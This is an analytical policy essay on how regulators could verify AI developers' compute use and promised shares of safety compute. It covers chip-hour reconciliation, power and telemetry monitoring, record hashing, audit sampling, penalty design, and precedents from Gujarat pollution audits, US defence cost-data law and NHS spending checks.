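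Electricity use is hard to hide but doesn't translate directly into compute. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of computing equipment can run about 69,000 H100s, or enough of the newer GB200s to match about 121,000 H100s. A site's rated power may also differ from what it draws. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) quotes a grid planner who could not tell how much demand a site rated at 100 megawatts would create. An overseer who has only the electricity bill must also subtract cooling and other overheads, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

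Satellite images can reveal undeclared sites, mainly through their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this method as reliable above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but says it may fail below that. A developer could therefore keep 20,000 chips at three smaller sites with little risk of detection by satellite, though it would still have to buy or rent the chips from someone.

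China already combines several of these methods in its national compute statistics. Operators report quarterly, field inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The statistics count each chip at its theoretical peak performance, so they measure the amount of compute in a region but not its use.

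### Making the hours add up

Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips that are available 90 percent of the time. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, they provide about 788 million chip-hours. The developer's job records add up to 700 million. The missing 88 million, or 11 percent, must be idle time, faults or undeclared use.

That gap of 88 million chip-hours is enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. A run of that size is above the threshold in California's law on frontier models. The gap is also more than twice what the developer would use on safety research if it gave that research 5 percent of its available chip-hours.

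The overseer can narrow the gap by asking for evidence. Repair logs might account for 30 million chip-hours, and power readings might show that chips were idle for another 40 million. The remaining 18 million chip-hours, 2.3 percent of the total, would still be enough for a run of 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The overseer should check the availability figure too. If the chips were really available 95 percent of the time, the original gap was 132 million chip-hours instead of 88 million.

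Records can add up and still be false if a developer overstates how long jobs ran or leaves chips out of both sides of the comparison. Suppose it rents another 20,000 chips at an undeclared site, with the same availability, and uses all 158 million of their chip-hours for capability research. The records for the declared sites would not change. If they contain 70 million chip-hours of safety work, the developer would report a safety share of 10 percent when the real share is 8.2 percent. Only evidence from outside those sites, such as cloud bills and chip sales, would expose the undeclared chips.

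Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this kind of reconciliation compute accounting, and describe three ways to test whether declared jobs needed the chip-hours recorded for them. The simplest calculates how long an efficient operator would have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

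Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A training run of 10^25 operations on the chips above would take 5.6 million chip-hours at 50 percent utilisation and 7.0 million at 40 percent. If the overseer assumes 50 percent but an honest developer managed only 40, a fifth of the developer's hours look suspicious. Assuming 40 percent when the developer achieved 50 would let it hide 1.4 million chip-hours of other work in the declared run. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware, so the overseer needs data from similar jobs.

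The second method estimates the number of operations from sensors that measure power. This is complicated because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the energy per operation varies. The third method checks whether the pattern of power use or data traffic over time matches what the declared job should produce.

An overseer can also repeat short sections of a declared training run and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this as one way to verify a data centre's register of jobs. Once the overseer has verified enough jobs, it can check whether the remaining chip-hours would suffice for a violation. This works well for a ban on very large training runs, but less well for a promise about shares of compute, which can depend on much smaller amounts.

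### What cloud providers and sensors can tell

A cloud provider bills its customers for chips, so it knows which customer had which chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which providers use their allocation logs and billing records to calculate each customer's compute. They would multiply each chip's peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips. A customer could evade a limit by spreading its work over several providers, so the providers would probably need to share information.

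These logs are less informative when a developer rents an entire site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The bill can confirm how much capacity Anthropic has there, but if Anthropic schedules its own jobs, SpaceX has no record of how Anthropic divides that capacity between customers and research.

Sensors can provide some of the missing detail, because training and inference put different loads on a chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier used these recordings to separate training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It also detected most attempts to disguise training as inference.

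*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a chip's current with a recording of its operator's declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each chip in a group of 100,000 produced alarms that often, the overseer would receive about 11,000 an hour and would have to ignore all but the persistent ones. The method also depends on an honest recording. If the operator trains a model while making the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training.

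Software can make a similar distinction without new sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, without slowing the computation. An operator can falsify these readings, so other researchers measure power from outside the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current chips provide little data an outsider can trust, and tests timing and memory measurements as a substitute.

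Even a perfect classifier would not show how much compute a developer uses for research. Reinforcement learning also uses inference, so an overseer who counted all inference as customer service would overstate the customers' share. To correct this, the overseer would need to know which outputs went to customers.

### Records that a developer can't quietly alter

A developer could edit its job records after learning what an auditor wants to examine. To prevent this, the developer can give the overseer a cryptographic hash of each record when the job runs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer can therefore keep the record secret but can't later substitute another without being detected. The original record could still be false, so hashes are most useful when they are calculated from data that the overseer's equipment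 captured.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would do this for all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The overseer would receive only hashes, but could choose some at random and require the developer to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, a random sample of *k* records contains at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

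The device doesn't exist yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the developer from getting a hidden job's results out unnoticed, but it would not stop the job from running. It depends on somebody watching the building for other connections, and it can't detect chips elsewhere.

Other designs record what happens inside the data centre. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that saves fingerprints of intermediate results during fine-tuning, so that trusted hardware can later repeat a sample of the steps. This added 11 to 36 percent overhead to training. A developer that applied it to all its research could use more compute for verification than it currently uses for safety. Building network taps fast enough to capture the traffic between servers remains an open problem.

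Chips could also keep signed records of the code and data they process. This would give the overseer the most detail, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a determined attack. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What works now

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
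|---|---|---|
| Sales, accounts, power disclosures and satellite images | Rough total compute | In use |
| Inspections and electricity meters | Chips and power at declared sites | Feasible now |
| Cloud providers' logs and bills | Chip-hours available to each customer | Records exist, but providers would need to share them |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Signs of false records or hidden sites | Feasible with little preparation |
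| Power sensors | Training or inference | Tested on individual chips |
| Repeating parts of jobs | Whether a declared job took place | Works in research systems; large-scale use needs secure facilities |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether records match the data that crossed the network | Design |
| Secure records on the chip | Code and data that the chip processed | Partial versions exist, with doubtful security |

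Most of the unfinished methods are meant for treaties between hostile states, which might tamper with chips or build secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. A national regulator has an easier task because it can send auditors into a company to compare job records with internal messages and bills, and to interview the engineers who scheduled the jobs. It therefore has little reason to delay domestic checks on compute until secure chips exist, although the lack of such chips is a strong reason not to rely on the same checks in a treaty.

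### Why these methods don't reveal purpose

A developer might use reinforcement learning to reward a model for refusing to help build a weapon in one run and for solving a programming problem in another. Both runs can use the same chips, software and number of operations. A power meter or cloud bill would show no useful difference between them, and a hash of the record would show only that the developer hadn't changed it.

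An auditor with access to the code and data could see what each run rewarded. But if the second run taught the model to find security flaws, the auditor would still need to know whether the developer wanted to repair those flaws, sell a better programming tool, or both. Technical evidence can confirm that a job labelled as safety research ran and how many chip-hours it took, but whether the label is right depends on the definition of safety work and on someone's judgement of the project.

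### Official rules for counting compute

Existing laws count the compute used for a single model, mostly to decide which developers must follow them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the European Union's AI Act applies. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. Developers can estimate the operations by tracking chips and their use, or from the model's architecture. They must record their method, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent.

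California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Counting these together makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators were considering in 2025 combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

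Because these rules count one model at a time, they don't produce the totals that a share floor needs.

A 30 percent error rarely changes which side of a threshold a model falls on, and can do so only when the model is close to it. If a developer reports 5 × 10^25 operations, the true number is between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. But a 30-day run on 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example would be just above the threshold at 40 percent utilisation (1.04 × 10^25 operations) and below it at 30 percent (0.78 × 10^25).

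The same margin would make a promise of a small change impossible to verify. Suppose a developer used exactly 100 million chip-hours for capability research last year, promised a 5 percent cut, and now reports 95 million. With a 30 percent margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 66.5 to 123.5 million, so its research compute may have grown by almost a quarter. Even a 3 percent margin in both years would be too wide, because the real change could be anything from a cut of 10.5 percent to an increase of 0.9 percent.

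Much of this uncertainty disappears if the error is the same in both years. A meter that always reads 30 percent too high still shows the correct percentage change. If a developer measures safety compute and total compute with the same faulty meter, safety's share is also correct. An overseer checking a small change should insist on one method throughout and worry less about its absolute accuracy. But a developer that replaces its chips during the year also changes the error, because the conversion between old and new chips is an estimate. Keeping the same method also doesn't correct for chips missing from the count.

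### Keeping the records confidential

Developers can reasonably object that a list of jobs might reveal when the next model will be ready or which research methods have failed, and that checking the jobs themselves may require access to the model's weights, code and data. A competitor or a foreign government would value all of this information, and someone could steal it through the inspection system even if the inspectors are honest.

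For many questions, a developer could let auditors check its records on its premises and publish only the totals. For more sensitive checks, Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The overseer supplies and protects the machines so that the developer can't manipulate the test. The developer controls what information leaves the room, which might be only a pass or a fail. This would protect secrets well, but somebody has to build the facilities.

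Confidential computing is meant to do something similar on ordinary chips. It keeps data encrypted and lets only an agreed program use it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The technology's security is uncertain because, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions and related technologies in 2024.

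These protections suit questions that a program can answer, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. Deciding whether a project was safety research usually requires a person to read about it, and that person will remember what they read. The developer can limit what auditors learn by letting them examine a random sample of projects under supervision, with rules about what they may take away. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way, accompanied by representatives of the country they are inspecting. If 1 percent of jobs were mislabelled, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, although the auditors would still have to recognise it.

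## Audits and penalties

A developer considering a false report will weigh what it could gain against the chance of being caught and the consequences. An overseer can discourage false reports by auditing more reports, auditing them more thoroughly or imposing a larger penalty.

### When honesty pays

Let *g* be what the developer gains from a false report and *p* the probability that an audit exposes it. If it does, the overseer takes back the gain and adds a fine *F*. The developer therefore keeps *g* with probability 1 − *p* and pays *F* with probability *p*. Honesty pays when

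*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*, which gives *F* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

A fine equal to the gain from a false report is enough to deter it if the overseer catches half of all false reports, but the fine must be nine times the gain if the overseer catches only one in ten. Moving 1 percent of Anthropic's compute to safety would have redirected about $188 million in the first nine months of 2026. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $1.7 billion to deter a developer from filing a false report to avoid a cost of that size.

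Few laws allow such fines, and a company may be unable to pay them, as FERC found when both Maine paper mills went bankrupt. Raising *p* is usually more practical, and it depends on whether the overseer audits the report and detects the lie. An overseer that audits half of all reports and recognises four in five of the false ones has a *p* of 0.4, so the fine need only be 1.5 times the gain. Keeping old records also raises *p*, because later audits can expose an old lie. If four yearly audits each have an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing the same report, the combined chance is 34 percent and the fine can fall to 1.9 times the gain.

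The formula assumes that the overseer can take back the gain. A developer that used mislabelled compute to finish a better model six months early would keep part of its lead even after repaying the cost of the chips, so the fine would also have to cover the value of that lead. A smaller fine is enough to deter a developer that fears for its reputation.

### Which reports to audit

Checking reports that nobody has a reason to fake wastes money. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a contract in which one party sees what a project earned and the other must pay for an inspection to find out. If inspections can't be random, the best contract sets a fixed payment and requires an inspection only when the first party says it earned too little to pay in full. Similarly, a bank doesn't investigate a borrower who repays a loan on time.

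If a developer is charged for each unit of safety compute below a share floor, the overseer can usually accept its report of a large shortfall, because the report costs the developer money. The ratchet effect is an exception, since a developer may accept a charge now to keep next year's target low. The reports worth auditing are those that claim the floor was met. Honest developers will file those too, so auditing all of them is expensive. Townsend showed that random inspections can do better than fixed ones. With only a handful of developers, an overseer could audit each one every year but choose the quarter at random, after the developer has filed all four reports.

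### Drawing a sample of jobs

An auditor can't read the file on every job, but can randomly sample the chip-hours that the developer labelled as safety and examine the job each one belonged to. A job that used 10,000 chip-hours is therefore a hundred times as likely to come up as one that used 100. If 5 percent of those chip-hours are mislabelled, the chance that 59 draws include at least one mislabelled chip-hour is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent.

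The weighting matters because a few large jobs can make up much of the total. In a report of 1 million chip-hours of safety work, for example, half might come from five equally large jobs and half from 5,000 small ones. If one of the large jobs was really capability research, a tenth of the total is false. A sample of 59 jobs chosen with equal probability has about a 1 percent chance of including that job. With 59 draws weighted by chip-hours, the chance is 99.8 percent.

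Finding an error takes fewer draws than estimating how common errors are. If 3 of the 59 draws turn out to be mislabelled, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. Estimating a rate of about 5 percent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 draws. The sample also excludes jobs missing from the log, so the overseer first has to reconcile the log with the available chip-hours. If the promise was to double safety compute, the auditor should also sample last year's capability jobs for safety work that the developer left out of its baseline.

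For each job, the auditor would first read the request for chips, which records what the researcher said before the run. The auditor would then read the code and data to see what the model had to do, and later messages and reports to see who used the results. A developer can more easily write a request to please an auditor than disguise what happened afterwards. If a product team built the method into its next model and nobody working on safety ever discussed it, the safety label is probably wrong.

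When a job's purpose is ambiguous, auditors can miss mislabelled jobs and reject correct labels. If an auditor recognises only half of the mislabelled jobs because the rest have a plausible safety rationale, the chance of finding at least one in 59 draws falls from 95 to 78 percent, and the auditor needs 119 draws to restore it to 95 percent. If the auditor wrongly rejects 4 percent of correct labels, a developer that labelled every job correctly has a 91 percent chance of at least one objection in 59 draws.

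### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Heavily polluting plants there must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

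The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

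Under the old rules, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for dust in boiler smoke were just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. The auditors reported that 7 percent of readings exceeded the limit, while the repeat checks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

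Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where a serious penalty was likely. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up fewer than 10 percent of the regulator's actions when a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but more than 70 percent when it exceeded ten times the limit.

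Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but they did not randomise that part. They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

An AI overseer could copy most of this by charging every developer a fee and using the money to pay auditors that it assigns. The scheme would be weaker for AI for two reasons. Few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer, so the same auditor would soon return to the same company, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Competent reviewers can also disagree in good faith about whether a job was safety research, while two instruments in the same chimney should give similar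 readings. Before paying auditors for accuracy, an overseer should have two of them label the same sample independently and see how often they agree.

### Cost data in defence contracts

When the US government buys a weapon that only one company makes, it can't compare bids. A 1962 law, now called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act, therefore requires the company to disclose the cost data behind its offer and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they aren't, the government can reduce the price.

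The law distinguishes facts from judgements. A company doesn't have to certify its forecast of labour costs, but it must disclose the facts it based the forecast on, such as what it paid last year or a supplier's latest quote. The same distinction would help with AI baselines. An auditor can't certify a developer's projection of 400 million chip-hours, but can check whether the developer disclosed all of its chip orders, delivery dates and board papers when it made the projection.

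Breaking this law can be expensive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* (2024) describes how employees of the missile maker gave false information in negotiations over two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one for a radar. The government overpaid by $111.2 million. Raytheon agreed to pay that back, along with a criminal penalty of $146.8 million, and to accept an independent monitor for three years. It also agreed to a civil settlement of $428 million covering numerous contracts between 2009 and 2020. (The total of $950 million includes penalties for bribery in Qatar.)

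The formula above implies that taking back $111.2 million and adding a fine of $146.8 million makes honesty at least as profitable as cheating only if the chance of detection is at least 43 percent. That calculation leaves out the civil settlement, the cost of the monitor and the risk of losing future contracts, all of which strengthen the deterrent. It also leaves out the delay before punishment, which weakens the deterrent; the first of the two schemes began in 2012. The criminal penalty included a 25 percent reduction, partly for cooperation. Such discounts give companies a reason to hand over evidence.

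Congress has since narrowed the law. For contracts entered into after 30 June 2026, it applies only above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). Another change exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors, meaning companies that have had no contract under the government's full cost accounting standards for at least a year, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An AI developer that fits this definition could sell safety tests to the Department of Defense without certifying what they cost.

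### A spending promise that accountants check

The closest existing parallel to a promise to spend on safety is in the National Health Service in England. Its 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for health care in their areas, must increase mental-health spending at least as fast as their overall funding grows. NHS England's *Assurance engagement of the mental health investment standard 2024/25* sets out how independent accountants check that they do.

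NHS England calculates each board's target, adding any shortfall from earlier years, and gives it directly to the accountants so that a board can't quote a lower one. A published list defines which spending counts. Spending on dementia and learning disabilities doesn't count, and neither do temporary grants. A board must treat each category the same way in both years, so it can't lower its baseline by changing definitions. If it finds an old mistake, it can correct its figures in a data review, and NHS England recalculates the target.

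The accountants then trace a sample of the spending back to invoices and contracts and check that each item fits the definition. They don't test the records of hospitals and other outside bodies, or question clinicians' estimates of how much of a patient's care was for mental health. They also don't comment on whether different boards made the same assumptions, so one board's total may not be comparable with another's.

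Even with clear definitions, auditors can't always tell what an item was for. The accounting firm KPMG declined to give a conclusion on the 2022/23 statement of the board for Mid and South Essex because it couldn't determine, from the board's information or any other evidence, whether a considerable number of the items in its sample met the definition of mental-health spending. Auditors of AI compute and safety spending would probably face this problem more often, because a log entry may give only a project code, while a hospital invoice at least names a service.

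The scheme also has weaknesses that an AI version shouldn't copy. Each board hires and pays its own accountant, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. A board that misreports has to correct its statement and explain the error, but the guidance includes no fine. The reports for the year to March 2025 weren't due until April 2026. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute would have quadrupled in that time.

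All of the boards or their predecessors met the standard in three of the four years from 2020/21, and 41 of 42 met it in the other, according to *Mental Health Services* (Kinnock, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. This could mean that the standard works, or that it is loose enough for almost any board to meet. The independent reviews end with 2024/25, after which boards only have to disclose their compliance in their annual reports and accounts.

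The table compares what the two schemes settle in advance with what AI developers' promises have left open.

| | Defence cost data | NHS mental-health spending | AI safety promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Facts about costs, separate from judgements | Published categories; clinicians divide mixed cases | Whatever the developer decides |
| Point of comparison | Data the company had when the parties agreed the price | A target that NHS England calculates | Often vague, such as compute "secured to date" |
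| Past errors | The government can reduce the price | A data review corrects the target | No rule |
| Who checks | Government auditors and investigators | An accountant hired by the board | Evaluators invited by the developer |
| Result of a false figure | Repayment, and possibly civil or criminal penalties | Correction and an explanation | Mainly damage to reputation |

### Auditors inside AI companies

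In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who said such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the details. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors and Anthropic was bringing in evaluators, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

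Anthropic's evaluators should cover its compute shares, because the company has said they will monitor the metrics it published in September. OpenAI has made no comparable statement about how it splits its compute, and its evaluators may look only at how its models behave. METR had extensive access for its October assessment of Anthropic but couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative. An evaluator checking the 6 percent figure would therefore need the right to publish its own estimate, even if the job records stayed secret.

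These evaluators would work under conditions closer to Gujarat's old rules than its new ones, because the developer chooses them and can decline to renew the arrangement. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that both internal evaluation teams and hired outsiders can come under undue pressure. Developers could reduce that pressure without waiting for a law by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign the evaluators, and having a second team repeat part of the work.

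The White House Accord calls for an external auditor, but this adds little so far. The agreement is only 308 words long, and in October the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor compliance. The accord does not define safety compute or give a figure to test, so an auditor could examine a company's controls in detail without checking how it divides its chips between safety and other work.

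State audit rules could fill part of this gap. An audit duty like the one in Illinois covers safety compute only if the law, or the safety framework that the auditor tests, includes a commitment about it. California's registry of auditors concerns who does the audits and leaves open whether they would measure safety compute.

### Laws against false statements

California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A false figure for safety compute might break either rule, though a developer could argue that the first doesn't apply because the figure doesn't describe risk management. The second would clearly apply if the developer had put the promised share of compute for safety in its framework, as Dean and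 Larsen propose for compute disclosures.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't require the developer to give up what it gained. If a false report saved a developer $188 million, the developer would still be left with $187 million after paying the maximum penalty for one violation, even if the attorney general were certain to catch it. Several false statements could count as separate violations, but it would take 188 to cancel the gain. For a company of this size, the penalty deters false reports mainly by making them public.

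A developer can also avoid these penalties by putting a promise in a document that the law doesn't enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, while keeping its older and broader Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that violating the newer framework exposes the company to penalties under SB 53. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". For the penalties to cover a promise of safety compute, the promise would need to be in the document that the law enforces.

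When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its business would give the nonprofit overseeing it the resources and staff reasonably required for its mission. This commitment covers inputs but specifies no amount, baseline or unit. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, and asked OpenAI to publish specific figures that others could track over time. The attorneys general could request the same figures and set the definitions themselves.

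Securities law provides larger remedies. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, investors generally must prove intent or recklessness. In both cases, the false statement must matter to a reasonable investor. Moving $188 million from the safety line to the capability line would leave Anthropic's total spending and losses unchanged, so a court might well decide that the misstatement would not matter to such an investor.

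### Employees who report false figures

Raytheon's civil settlement included a lawsuit brought by Karen Atesoglu, a former employee, who received $4.2 million of the money. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. The Act applies when someone makes a false claim for government money. An engineer could use it against a developer that billed the government for safety research it never did, but generally not against one that falsely reported meeting a share floor.

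SB 53's new protections cover employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who schedule computing jobs may not qualify, though they would be among the first to notice relabelling. An overseer who relies on self-reported compute should extend the protection to anyone who handles the records.

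Employees also need to know what they may disclose. In October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The public can't judge from these statements who was right, but disputes like this may discourage others from coming forward. A contract could prevent some of them by specifying which records employees may give the overseer and who should receive them.

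### Cost, secrecy and honest mistakes

Audits cost little compared with the compute at stake. If a reviewer needs a day for each of 460 jobs and a second reviewer repeats the work, an audit takes about four person-years. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that is $2 million, or about 1 percent of the cost of moving 1 percent of Anthropic's compute. The developer's own engineers would also have to answer questions, and their time may be harder to replace than the money. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though both numbers rest on strong assumptions.

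Leaks are a more serious objection, since an auditor who reads 460 job files will learn a lot about a developer's research. Sampling only the jobs labelled as safety reduces this risk, because most of a developer's commercial secrets are in its capability research. But auditors can't use that sample to find safety work left out of a baseline. A developer that has promised an increase must therefore show its auditors more than one that has promised a floor, unless it agrees to publish its safety research, which would make much of the secrecy unnecessary.

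Penalties can also punish honest developers. If auditors wrongly reject 4 percent of correct labels, a rule that fines developers for any mislabelled job would fine almost all of them. Developers would respond by labelling only the most obvious safety work, or by refusing to publish figures. SB 53 avoids this by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The NHS lets boards correct their statements before any penalty applies. Both approaches also make deliberate false reporting less risky for developers, who can claim that the error was a mistake.

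The direction of the errors helps distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate misreporting. If honest mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower the safety total, the chance that eight errors would all favour the developer would be 1 in 256. Researchers who sincerely overrate the safety value of their work could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone justifies only correcting the total and drawing a larger sample. Before imposing a heavy fine, the overseer should also have evidence that someone knew the labels were wrong, such as a message asking staff to find more safety hours before the quarter closed.
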